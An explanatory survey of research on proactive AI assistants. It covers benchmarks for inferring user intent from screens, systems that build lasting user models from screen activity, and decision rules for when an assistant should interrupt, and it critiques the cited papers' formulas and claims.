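PIRA-Bench, released in March 2026, contains 100 trajectories from phones and desktop computers, averaging about 32 screenshots each. Chai and colleagues added noise to every trajectory, such as idle scrolling and aimless switching between apps, and made some trajectories entirely out of noise. They also paired each trajectory with three user profiles, because the same screens can call for different suggestions. After a housing search, for instance, the model is expected to suggest that a wealthy user buy an expensive property and that a student rent a cheap one. This tests whether a model uses the profile, though a real student might be searching for a parent.

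Three people labelled each case separately, and the benchmark kept only the intents that at least two of them had found. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, compares a tested model's intents with these. The final score is average F1 multiplied by *s*, the penalty for inventing intents in empty trajectories. The value of *s* is hard to interpret directly, but turning its formula round recovers *n*, the average number of invented intents:

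*n* = e^(1/*s* − 1) − 1

For GPT-5.2 without PIRF, *s* is 0.3131. So 1/*s* − 1 is 2.19, e to that power is 8.97, and *n* is about 8. The table gives *n* for every setup and the published scores as percentages. In the plain setup, the model received ten screenshots at a time and answered at the end of each batch. F1 is an average over trajectories, so it doesn't equal the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it.

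| Model | Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 | Invented intents per empty trajectory | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Plain | 31.95 | 83.37 | 40.75 | 8.0 | 12.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | PIRF | 50.52 | 84.54 | 54.68 | 2.6 | 24.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain | 48.57 | 69.97 | 45.08 | 1.8 | 22.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | PIRF | 53.05 | 78.97 | 56.58 | 2.3 | 25.68 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Plain | 40.47 | 69.36 | 46.58 | 2.3 | 21.18 |
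| Qwen3.5-Plus | PIRF | 42.07 | 70.21 | 49.87 | 2.0 | 23.73 |
| Seed-1.8 | Plain | 43.53 | 68.74 | 47.68 | 1.8 | 23.29 |
| Seed-1.8 | PIRF | 51.82 | 72.67 | 55.71 | 1.7 | 28.05 |
| Humans | – | 98.76 | 89.67 | 93.89 | 0.04 | 90.35 |

GPT-5.2 found nearly as many of the real intents as the human evaluators did, but it also reported many that didn't exist. Having a model keep a list, as PIRF does, doesn't reliably make it more restrained. With PIRF, GPT-5.2's invented intents fell from 8 to 2.6 per trajectory with no real intents, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 1.8 to 2.3. Gemini's final score improved only because it did better on trajectories that contained real intents.

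Seed-1.8 averaged 1.7 invented intents per empty trajectory, while the human evaluators invented about one in every 25 empty trajectories. Chai and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe the model as conservative and say that it rarely hallucinates during noise.

The team then reran the PIRF versions without the noise, using only trajectories with real intents. GPT-5.2's precision was 92.23% on the clean trajectories and 50.52% on the noisy ones, while its recall hardly changed. It made about 12 good suggestions for every bad one on clean trajectories, but only about one for every bad one with noise. Noise lowered the other three models' precision by 31 to 40 percentage points. So these models can interpret screens that belong to a task, but they are bad at recognising when a screen isn't part of one.

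The human score should be read with caution too. Onlookers labelled the trajectories, so the benchmark measures agreement with what onlookers would infer, which may differ from what the phone's owner wanted. The majority rule also discards most of the intents that people disagree about, which may explain why humans did so well here when the written intents in the earlier research matched only 76% to 80% of the time. The evaluators also took 15 to 20 times as long as the models. Still, none of this comes close to explaining the 62-point gap. Newer models may have narrowed it, since the ones in the table date from March 2026 or earlier.

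### Noticing that someone is stuck

Lumière's designers wanted to help people who were struggling with a program, and the benchmark *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether multimodal models can recognise such people. It uses 67.5 hours of recordings from 120 sessions, in which 54 novices worked on open-ended tasks in ten programs, including Photoshop, PowerPoint, Premiere Pro and Excel. The novices thought aloud as they worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro used this narration to draft labels, which people then checked. The tested models received only the video, as 32 frames from each clip.

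GUIDE has several tests. In one, the model assigns a clip to one of nine behaviour states, such as exploring options, performing actions, debugging or frustration. In another, it picks the user's immediate intent from four choices. It also has to decide whether the user needs help and, if so, pick the right kind from four choices. The table shows accuracy in percent. "With context" means the researchers also gave the model the correct behaviour state and intent.

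| Model | Behaviour state | Intent | Help needed? | Help needed? With context | Kind of help | Kind of help, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.6 | 71.4 | 39.5 | 59.4 | 55.0 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 67.8 | 69.8 | 82.4 | 52.7 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9 | 65.4 | 53.6 | 78.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.3 | 61.2 | 49.7 | 87.9 | 46.0 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.7 | 60.8 | 46.1 | 79.7 | 31.3 | 79.8 |
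| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.0 | 62.7 | 52.8 | 77.4 | 46.1 | 80.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 22.6 | 46.1 | 34.9 | 46.8 | 27.0 | 73.0 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 21.6 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 23.7 | 73.9 |

Random guessing would score 11% on behaviour state and 25% on intent or kind of help. Deciding whether help is needed is harder than it looks from the table, because the user needs help in most of the clips. A program that always answered "yes" would be right 66% of the time, more often than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its F1 would be about 79%, slightly above Gemini's 77%.

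Most of the models tended to miss needs for help rather than report false ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected a need, it was right 88% of the time, but it detected only 9% of the needs. The models often misclassified frustration or debugging as confident work or exploration. For example, someone who keeps pressing undo may be lost or may be trying out colours, and the models tended to classify such behaviour as not needing help.

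With context, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether help was needed rose from 50% to 88%, and InternVideo2.5-8B gained 50 points at identifying the kind of help. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents need a structured understanding of the user. That seems right, but the gains depend on perfect context, which no real agent has. The benchmark defines the state "frustration" partly as being stuck, so telling a model that the user is in that state reveals most of the answer. In practice an agent would have to infer the state itself, and the best model did so correctly less than half the time.

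A live agent also has to decide before the episode is over. The models were less accurate when they saw only the first quarter, half or three quarters of a clip, and their accuracy generally improved as they saw more. An agent that waits is therefore usually more accurate, but the user has more time to solve the problem alone or give up.

### Too eager or too timid

The models in PIRA-Bench made too many suggestions, while most of those in GUIDE often missed when users needed help. Differences between the models can't fully explain this, because the same model can make both kinds of error. Qwen3-VL-8B caught only 34% of the moments in GUIDE when a user needed help. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026) reports a test of the same model on 315 states of a user interface, 215 of which called for a suggestion. With one simple method, the model made a suggestion in 98.6% of those 215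 states and in 98% of the 100 where it should have stayed silent. MAI-UI-8B, another small model, made a suggestion every time under three of the five methods tested.

A likely reason is how each test poses the question. A model asked to judge whether a novice is struggling may wait for obvious signs of trouble, while a model asked to supply an intent can find one in almost any screen. An agent that relies on prompting alone can also step in too rarely. Shao and colleagues found that Coco caught only 8% to 19% of useful moments before it had adapted to the user. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that was cautious in one product will be cautious in another.

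F1 can hide false alarms. On the 315 states, a rule that always makes a suggestion scores 81.1%. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* proposes ExpActivator, a method that cut Qwen3-VL-8B's false alarms from 98% to 36% of the states where it should have stayed silent. Yet the model's F1 with ExpActivator was 81.0%, very slightly below the rule's.

Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive Before Reasoning*, argue that separate models should decide whether to make a suggestion and what to suggest, because the first decision calls for caution and the second for a broad search through possibilities. Their phone system starts with a small network that estimates the probability that a suggestion is needed. The network uses the user's profile and the whole sequence of screens, and separately processes the last four screens for signs of what is happening now. If the probability is below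 a threshold, the system makes no suggestion and does not run the large model.

If the probability is high enough, the small network picks the five most likely of 14 kinds of situation, which removes about two thirds of the possible functions. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, then chooses a function and fills in the details, but it can also offer nothing. In the dinner example, the small network might pick messaging and restaurants but rule out fitness, and the larger model would then work out that the table is for two.

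On a benchmark called ProactiveMobile, this design raised the success rate from the benchmark baseline's 20.82% to 41.15%, cut false triggers from 13.76% to 7.21%, and reduced expected computation by 69.3%. The team had also trained the larger model further, so the split may not fully explain the better suggestions. The saving in computation follows directly from the design, and it would be greater in ordinary use if most moments require no suggestion.

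## Building a lasting model of the user

PIRA-Bench gave each model a ready-made profile of the user. A real agent has to write the profile itself, from the same record it uses to infer intents, and keep it up to date. This profile is the agent's user model, a lasting set of beliefs about the user's habits, preferences, projects and circumstances.

An agent can rarely decide what would help from one screen. The chat about Olmo contains a day, a time and a restaurant, but it doesn't show that the user always books by phone or is short of money this month. Shao and colleagues tested how much earlier context matters to Coco, their desktop agent, by removing it and leaving only the current screens. F1 fell by between 0.02 and 0.17 in all six combinations of model and adaptation method. They removed Coco's latest notes along with its longer-term beliefs, so the test doesn't show how much the longer-term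 beliefs contribute on their own.

Giving the model the whole record wouldn't work for long either. Months of notes are too bulky, and most of them never matter again. The agent should keep the beliefs that could change a later decision, and record for each one a confidence level, the supporting evidence, and how long it is likely to stay true.

### From screenshots to propositions

The General User Model (GUM), which Shaikh and colleagues used to find the suit rental, stores these things. It starts with observations, factual records with a source and a time. Its screen recorder takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a multimodal model transcribes the text and describes the user's actions across up to ten frames. A second recorder collects notifications. A privacy filter can block an observation from further processing.

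Next, a language model turns the observations into sentences about the user, which Shaikh and colleagues call propositions. It writes its reasoning before each proposition. In one example, the screenshots show Shaikh switching between YouTube and Overleaf, an editor for scientific papers. The model's reasoning is that he seems distracted by a recipe video, and the resulting proposition is "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing".

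The model also rates its confidence in each proposition from 1 to 10, and GUM divides the rating by ten. GUM uses this rating instead of the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, which tend to be overconfident. The prompt includes an instruction to be cautious, because the user may have only glanced at an app that appears on the screen. A separate decay score describes how quickly the proposition will go out of date.

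GUM then searches for older propositions on the same subject using BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. To avoid returning the same belief several times, GUM scores each candidate as half its relevance minus half its similarity to the results already chosen. A language model then labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new proposition. BM25 can miss a match if the wording differs, as with "phones restaurants to reserve" and "books tables by calling", which have no words in common. Shaikh and colleagues note that a search based on meaning could easily replace BM25.

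Finally, GUM revises similar propositions together, using the observations behind them. When Shaikh also sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, GUM merged the two propositions into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes". Each had a confidence of 6, and the merged one got 10. Shaikh admits to the habit, but two observations are weak evidence for "regularly". Contradictory evidence can lower a proposition's confidence. If it reaches zero, the proposition stays in storage, where the user can still inspect it, but searches leave it out by default.

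### How fast a belief should fade

When GUM searches, it reduces the relevance of older propositions:

adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−decay × 2 × age in days)

Shaikh and colleagues introduce the decay score with two example propositions. "Author is a Ph.D. student", which stays true for years, gets 1.0. "Author is debugging a memory leak", which may be over by evening, gets 0.6. These examples imply that a high score means slow decay, but in the formula it makes a proposition fade faster.

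For example, an agent about to offer to book Olmo might search for relevant propositions and find two. One is a week old, has a relevance of 6, and says the user books by phone. The other is a day old, has a relevance of 10, and says the user agreed to dinner. If the lasting habit of booking by phone gets a score of 1.0, its adjusted relevance is 6 × exp(−14), or about 0.000005, so it is effectively lost. The dinner plan, with a score of 0.6, gets 10 × exp(−1.2), or about 3. If low scores mean slow decay and the habit gets 0.1, its adjusted relevance is 6 × exp(−1.4), or about 1.5, and it still has a good chance of appearing in the results.

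Other parts of the paper conflict on which direction is right. In the ice cream example, the decay scores fall from 4 and 2 to 1 as passing observations become a habit, which fits the formula. But in the prompt for Gumbo, an assistant built on GUM, a score of 10 means that a suggestion will stay useful. Coco's prompts, which Shao and colleagues adapted from GUM's, also use 10 for durable beliefs.

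The documentation for the released code also doesn't specify which end of the decay scale is slow. General User Models' *Models API Reference* lists decay only as an optional whole number. In the *Core API Reference*, the query function passes the search to another function, and the page doesn't show how that function handles decay. Anyone who builds on GUM can test this by storing a few dated propositions and checking which ones fade.

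If propositions with high scores are meant to last, replacing the score with one minus the score would fix the formula. The phone habit would then never fade, and the dinner plan would keep 45% of its relevance after a day. As printed, the formula makes even a proposition with a score of 0.1 fade quickly, losing half its relevance every three and a half days and keeping only 0.25% after 30 days.

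If beliefs fade too fast, GUM can also fail to correct them, because it uses the same search to find beliefs that new evidence contradicts. Suppose the user starts booking online. If the old belief about phoning no longer appears in the results, GUM may store the new belief without changing the old one. Shaikh and colleagues describe an option to search without decay, which would be the sensible choice when revising beliefs.

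Mem0, a memory system for AI agents, has an optional feature that ranks memories partly by how recently they were used. It multiplies a memory's ranking score by about 1.5 just after a search has retrieved it, and by 0.4 to 0.6 after weeks without use. The multiplier never goes below 0.3, so a search can still return an old memory that fits the query well. But a false belief that the agent keeps retrieving will stay near the top of the ranking.

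Neither method can detect that a belief has become false. If the user gets a pay rise and the payslip never appears on the screen, the belief that they are short of money may fade, but the agent has no reason to replace it.

### How often GUM was right

Shaikh and colleagues tested GUM on email and then on screen use. In the email study, 18 people each gave it their last 200 emails, excluding promotions and social media messages. On average, they judged 76.15% of a sample of its propositions to be true. In the second study, GUM processed five people's screens for five days, and 79% of the sampled propositions were true.

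Accuracy alone is a weak test because vague propositions are easy to get right. One correct proposition was that a participant is aware of the risks of investing, "including the possible loss of money", which is true of most adults. Versions of GUM without retrieval, or without retrieval and revision, were about as accurate as the full system. But participants preferred the full system's propositions, which won 62% of comparisons, while the reduced versions won 46% and 42%.

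The studies also tested calibration, meaning whether propositions with a confidence of 0.7 are true about 70% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues measured it with the Brier score:

Brier = (1/*n*) × Σ(*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *p* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the proposition is true and 0.81 if it is false. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

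A useful baseline for a Brier score is the score of a forecaster who knows the average accuracy, *a*, and gives it as the probability that each proposition is true. This forecaster's squared error is (1 − *a*)² on true propositions and *a*² on false ones, which averages *a*(1 − *a*).

| Study | Share true | GUM's Brier score | Constant forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, 18 people | 76.15% | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.18 |
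| Screen use, 5 people | 79% | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.17 |

On email, GUM did no better than the constant forecaster, within the margin of error. On screen use, it did much worse than the constant forecaster and slightly worse than always predicting 0.5.

A Brier score equals the calibration error, minus a term for how well the confidence scores separate true propositions from false ones, plus *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of propositions that are true. The second term can't be negative, so the calibration error for screen use must be at least 0.28 − 0.17, or about 0.11. Its square root is about 0.34, which means GUM's confidence was typically off by a third or more of the whole scale. A system that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.45, when 79% were true, would get the same Brier score.

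Shaikh and colleagues call GUM well calibrated in both studies. The email results give this some support, but the screen results don't. In the email study, the plot of confidence against accuracy shows mostly modest errors, and every proposition with a confidence of 10 was true.

Most of the error came from underconfidence, which the team prefers to overconfidence. That preference is reasonable for an agent that acts on its beliefs, but if the agent used only beliefs with a confidence above 0.7, an underconfident GUM would make it ignore many true ones.

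The comparison is less exact because of how the email study sampled propositions. Each person judged ten from the full GUM, chosen to cover different times and levels of confidence. GUM's ordinary output may contain fewer doubtful propositions, so its Brier score in normal use could be better or worse than 0.17. The constant forecaster also has an unfair advantage because it is given the average accuracy in advance. On the other hand, the sample's wide range of confidence made it easier to show that GUM's scores carry information. For now, developers can use the scores to rank beliefs, but they should adjust them against users' own judgements before treating them as probabilities.

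Retrieval seems to improve calibration more than accuracy. Without it, GUM's Brier score on email was 0.36, although its accuracy was only three points lower. A model that can't retrieve earlier evidence has little basis for setting its confidence.

Some mistakes came from treating whatever reached the user as a sign of what the user cares about. A few models built from email focused on one hobby or a recent purchase, and one participant said the account's emails were "not representative of my life". *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) presents a system that infers life goals from computer use. Its prompt for describing screenshots tells the model that what is on the screen may not reflect what the user believes or is actively doing. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) goes further, prompting the model to infer what users think and feel from what they do. Such inferences could make an agent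 more useful, but the record of a user's activity can rarely confirm them.

### Keeping only what repeats

GUM can infer something about a user from a single wedding invitation, whereas *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on repetition. It uses two months of phone records from 91 people, about 200 per person. Each record contains an instruction, the time, the setting, the user's actions and the screens. The paper divides what people wanted into three layers. One-off moments are of no lasting use. Preferences are repeated choices that can fill gaps in a vague instruction, such as which app to use when the user just says "order a coffee". Routines recur in similar circumstances, so an agent can suggest them without any instruction.

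To find likely preferences and routines, the team compared each recent record with the most similar earlier ones. They measured how close the intents were in meaning and used entropy to measure how much the time and setting varied. Entropy is 0 when every earlier case happened at the same hour relative to the new one, and log₂4 ÷ log₂24, or about 0.44, when the cases are spread evenly over four different hours.

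Lyu and colleagues say that low entropy is a sign of a routine, but their printed formula adds entropy to the similarity score, so irregular timing would raise the total. Subtracting entropy would fit their explanation better. People later checked the candidates against each user's history, which should have limited any resulting errors in the labels.

The finished benchmark, AndroidIntent, has 775 preferences and 215 routines, or fewer than three routines per person. Some people had no clear routine. Signing in to apps made up 14.6% of the routines, while setting alarms, checking the weather and tracking workouts made up about 9% each. An agent that waits for routines will make safe but infrequent suggestions, and many of them will save only a few taps.

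Lyu and colleagues' agent, HIM-Agent, merges similar records into prototypes as new ones arrive, so it doesn't have to search every past tap. It then finds the user's preferences from the actions in these prototypes, and routines from the times and settings. The team reports that this memory improved the execution of vague instructions by 15.7% and proactive suggestions by 7.3%.

In the dinner example, HIM-Agent might learn which restaurant app the user prefers, but it would treat a first dinner at Olmo as a one-off. GUM could record the dinner at once, along with a guess that the user is trying to see more of this friend. HIM-Agent's design guards better against such guesses, while GUM's gives the agent more information to use in unfamiliar situations. A sensible agent could keep both kinds of belief and require repetition before it treats anything as a habit.

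### Linking beliefs to evidence

Coco uses GUM's method to write propositions, but bases them on notes from its observing model. It stores the notes and propositions in a bipartite graph, where each link joins a proposition to a note that supports it. The released version of GUM similarly links propositions to observations, and one observation can support several propositions.

If Coco had noted "dinner on Sunday" by mistake, a developer could follow these links from that note to every proposition that depends on it. Coco's prompts instruct the model to cite only the notes that directly support each proposition, and not to treat visible content as proof of a lasting preference. When Coco revises a proposition, it also updates the links.

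Besides the latest notes, the observing model receives the propositions closest in meaning to the current activity. If it decides to help, Coco passes this context to a second agent that carries out the task. That agent can search the memory again while it works, so the observing model doesn't have to predict everything the task will require.

Shao and colleagues compared this memory with Mem0's on standard tests of answering questions about long conversations. The small model Qwen 3.5 9B built both memories, and a larger model used them to answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, as judged by GPT-5.5. "None" means that the answering model had no separate memory and relied on its own context.

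| Answering model | Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM-100K | BEAM-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 93.6 | 94.4 | 58.1 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mem0 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 67.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Coco | 95.1 | 82.2 | 75.0 | 67.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 91.6 | 90.4 | 53.9 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mem0 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 71.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Coco | 94.5 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
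| Kimi K3 | None | 92.3 | 92.0 | 60.1 | 39.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Mem0 | 79.6 | 72.6 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Coco | 95.7 | 83.4 | 71.9 | 72.5 |

Coco's memory beat Mem0's in every comparison, and its advantage over no memory was largest on the two BEAM tests. On LongMemEval, where the conversations fit into the model's context, the model scored 9 to 15 points higher with no memory. Turning a record into notes loses details, so an agent should use the original text when it fits.

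These tests measure whether a memory system can retrieve facts stated in a conversation. A user model also needs correct inferences about things nobody stated, so a high score on BEAM doesn't show that Coco's propositions about a user are true.

### New users and life away from the screen

A new agent has no history to draw on, a problem known as cold start. In the screen study, GUM spent its first 24 hours learning silently before the assistant made suggestions. Coco made suggestions from the start of its week-long trial, but six of the ten participants got no helpful ones on the first day. Waiting a day avoids some bad first impressions, but 24 hours is too short to reveal a weekly habit, and a first day spent on an unusual project could mislead the agent.

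Asking the user is often quicker than observing them. Participants in the screen study could enter personal details when they installed the assistant. One suggested that it also ask when its confidence was low, for example about whether they knew PowerPoint. One question about how the user likes to book restaurants could replace weeks of observation, but an agent that asked about every uncertain inference would soon be as annoying as one that made too many suggestions.

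Even a long record leaves out most of what happens away from the computer. One participant wished GUM could capture their phone activity. GUM can accept other kinds of data, and Shaikh gave it his exercise logs and step counts. GUM inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that he was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise. That may have been right, but the data would look the same if he had only stopped logging his workouts.

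*SERUM* (2026) describes a system that builds user models from first-person video, using 61 recordings of activities such as coding, cooking and exercise. The system represents each person's activity as a graph of states, weights the links by how often one state follows another, and uses the graph to predict the next action. If "chop onions" usually leads to "heat the pan", an agent could offer a timer at the right moment. A first-person camera might also record the friend saying in person that the table at Olmo is already booked, but a graph of actions would have no obvious place to store that fact.

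## Deciding when to interrupt

An agent can infer the right intent and know the user well, and still offer help at a bad moment. In the dinner example, an offer to book Olmo might be welcome just after the user sends "sounds good" but irritating two minutes later, when the user is halfway through a formula. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* treats the decision to interrupt as a choice under uncertainty. The agent can't know whether the user wants help, but it can weigh the benefit to the user of a right guess against the harm of a wrong one.

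### A threshold for making an offer

Horvitz developed the method for LookOut, an assistant that worked inside the email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. The classifier was first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to check.

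If we leave out the option to ask, there are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the agent either steps in or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The agent calculates the expected utility of stepping in, which is the average utility of the two outcomes where it steps in, weighted by their probabilities. It does the same for staying silent, then picks the option with the higher expected utility.

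Shaikh and colleagues use a version of this rule in Gumbo, the assistant built on GUM. They give the outcome in which the agent rightly stays silent a utility of 0. B is the benefit of help that the user wants, C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, and C_FN is the cost of a missed need. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, Gumbo should interrupt when

*p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C_FP > −*p* × C_FN

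Moving every term that contains *p* to the left gives *p* × (B + C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the agent should interrupt when *p* is above the threshold

*p*\* = C_FP ÷ (B + C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose an offer to book Olmo has a benefit of 5, a false alarm has a penalty of 3 and a missed need has a penalty of 1. The threshold is 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33. If the user is deep in the spreadsheet and the penalty for a false alarm is 12, the threshold rises to 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. An agent that puts the chance that the user wants the booking at 0.5 in both cases should make the offer in the first and stay silent in the second.

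Horvitz says the threshold for acting is also lower on a larger screen, because an unwanted window hides less of the user's work, and when the user is in a hurry, because a missed need then does more harm. If the agent can also ask the user first, there are two thresholds. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one, so the agent should do nothing when the user is unlikely to want the action, ask when the probability is middling and act when it is high.

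### Whether the rule counts a loss twice

The formula adds B and C_FN, which looks like double counting. If the benefit of a booked table is that the user doesn't lose the evening, B already counts the lost evening.

Adding B and C_FN is correct if both are measured from the same zero point, as they are in Horvitz's version. Suppose the outcome is worth 0 when a user needs nothing and gets no offer, 5 when a user wants a table and gets help, and −1 when a user wants a table and gets no help. Help then makes a difference of 6, which is B + C_FN, or 5 + 1.

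Double counting is a risk when a language model supplies the numbers. Gumbo prompts its model to rate how helpful the assistance would be, and then how critical it would be if the user really needed it, considering "potential setbacks without help". The model could easily include the same setback in both ratings. Suppose a reminder is useful only because it prevents a setback rated 8, and the harm of a false alarm is also rated 8. The correct threshold is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5. If the model gives both ratings as 8, the threshold falls to 8 ÷ 24, or 0.33, and the agent will interrupt too often. Developers could avoid this by having the model rate only how much better off the user would be with help than without it.

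### Guessed costs and offers that pile up

LookOut learned its probabilities from how people handled their email, and users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. Gumbo has a language model guess both the probabilities and the utilities. Shaikh and colleagues see this as a way around a long-standing lack of data on how disruptive a particular interruption would be for a particular person, which few systems have had. But they didn't test whether the guesses matched how disruptive users found the interruptions. The guessed probabilities are doubtful too, because most models in GUIDE were poor at recognising when someone needed help, and those in PIRA-Bench often inferred intents that users didn't have.

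Gumbo's rating scale also limits how cautious it can be. The model rates the benefit and both costs from 1 to 10, so the highest possible threshold for interrupting is 10 ÷ (1 + 10 + 1), or 0.83. If the model estimates a 0.9 chance that the user wants help, the rule favours interrupting even during a job interview. The cost of 12 in the spreadsheet example is above the scale's maximum.

Shaikh and colleagues found that suggestions sometimes still "pour through" the rule. They explain that Horvitz's method treats each decision as independent, even though the value of another suggestion depends on how many the user has just received. A reminder about Olmo may be welcome on its own but is a nuisance if it arrives with four others.

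Gumbo generates five candidate suggestions each time it infers something new about the user, which gives rating errors more chances to let a useless one through. For example, if all five are useless and each has an independent 10% chance of being rated highly enough to pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

To limit how often suggestions appear, Shaikh and colleagues added a token bucket, a standard method of rate limiting. The bucket gains tokens at a fixed rate, each suggestion uses one, and an empty bucket blocks any more. Gumbo can show at most one suggestion a minute, which prevents a sudden flood but would still allow 480 in an eight-hour day. A simple bucket also lets through whatever arrives first, so a tip about slide transitions could use the last token just before a reminder about a flight.

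Real needs don't arrive evenly either. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and measured the gaps between the moments when people used AI tools. They calculated a burstiness score, (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ), where μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation. Events that occur at random at a steady average rate score 0. The recorded gaps scored 0.787, which means their standard deviation was more than eight times their average. People used AI tools several times in quick succession and then not at all for long periods. A fixed cap on offers is therefore likely to block some useful ones during busy spells and do little to prevent useless ones during quiet spells.

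It might be better to raise C_FP for each recent offer. If each one added 3 to C_FP in the first dinner example, the threshold would rise from 0.33 to 0.50 after one offer and 0.60 after two. The agent could still interrupt for an urgent and probable need, but it would have to wait on a doubtful one.

False alarms can also lead people to ignore later offers that would be useful. Shaikh's computer notified him of every email in his main inbox, so he generally ignored the notifications and missed the deadline for cheaper conference registration. When he later gave a language model his GUM and the same batch of notifications, it picked out only the one about the conference. Without the GUM, it had recommended showing him all of them, including one about an ice cream recipe.

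### What an interruption costs

Tang and colleagues draw on older research into interruptions. They cite Mark and others (2008) on the mental strain of badly timed interruptions, and Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) on the effort of resuming a task and recovering its context. They also cite Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) on the burden users face when an agent stays silent and they have to stop their work to look for help themselves.

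Interruptions are less disruptive when the user has just finished part of a task. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2005 study by Iqbal, Adamczyk, Bailey and a colleague, which found that mental workload falls at the boundaries between parts of a task. Someone who has just finished a paragraph or sent a message has less to keep in mind than someone halfway through a formula, and so loses less when interrupted.

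*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for programmers interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes for those interrupted while working on a program's architecture or security. It also cites a study of 4,910 tasks by 17 developers, in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than interruptions from outside. An agent that stays silent can therefore be disruptive too, if the programmer leaves the editor to search for an answer.

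Recovery times allow harms and benefits to be measured in minutes, which are easier to check than ratings from 1 to 10. Even a welcome offer breaks the user's concentration, so B has to be the benefit left after subtracting the time lost to the interruption. Suppose an offer to book a table would save the user three minutes, but any interruption would lose them ten minutes of concentration. The agent then shouldn't interrupt, even if it is certain that the user wants a table. If only false alarms broke concentration, and a missed need did no extra harm, the threshold would be 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77. Gumbo's prompt mentions disruption only in its question about false alarms, so its estimate of B may leave out the disruption from welcome offers.

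Ten minutes is probably far too high for a small message the user can read at a glance. The calculation applies to offers that pull someone away from difficult work.

### Timing studies with programmers

Programming is convenient for studying timing because code editors can detect clear events, such as running a program. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment comparing proactive chat assistants with an ordinary one that only answered questions. Participants with a proactive assistant completed 12% to 18% more tasks. When the assistant made suggestions more often, participants still got more done than with the ordinary one, but their preference for the proactive assistant fell by half.

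*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared different moments for an assistant to step in. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, using a different assistant for each. The first assistant only responded to requests. The second also offered help and edited code without being asked. The third, Codellaborator, added a cursor that showed where it was working and let students attach conversations to particular lines of code.

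A student could trigger the proactive assistants by going 30 seconds without activity, finishing a block of code, running the program, pasting several lines, adding a comment, or keeping text selected for 15 seconds. For most of these triggers, the language model could still decide not to respond. Of 398 proactive interventions, the students engaged with 53.3%, ignored or didn't notice 34.7%, and found 12.1% disruptive.

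Kuo and colleagues tested the timing of interruptions during ordinary work. For five working days, fifteen professional developers used Fleet, JetBrains's code editor, with an assistant that offered advice on code quality. The study recorded 229 offers on 18 machines. The assistant offered advice when a developer made an unclear request to the AI, declined an AI edit, or committed code, which means saving a finished set of changes to the project's history.

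| Moment of the offer | Study | Share engaged with |
|---|---|---|
| After pasting several lines | Pu and colleagues | 73.1% |
| After writing a comment | Pu and colleagues | 69.2% |
| After running the program | Pu and colleagues | 66.7% |
| After committing code | Kuo and colleagues | 52% |
| After an unclear request | Kuo and colleagues | 46% |
| After declining an AI edit | Kuo and colleagues | 31% |

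The studies' rates aren't directly comparable. Pu and colleagues counted an offer as successful if the student used it, for example by replying or adapting the code. Kuo and colleagues counted developers who opened the suggestion, whether or not they used it. Only 27% of their participants rated the suggestions as reliable.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that offers work best at natural boundaries, but the three moments they compared differed in more than timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work. After a declined edit, it offered more AI help to someone who had just turned some down, which one developer said felt "like advertisement". Developers dismissed 62% of those offers, and might have found them just as unwelcome at a better time. The gap between commits and unclear requests is only six percentage points, and just 35 offers involved an unclear request, so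 the study doesn't show that a commit is the better moment of the two.

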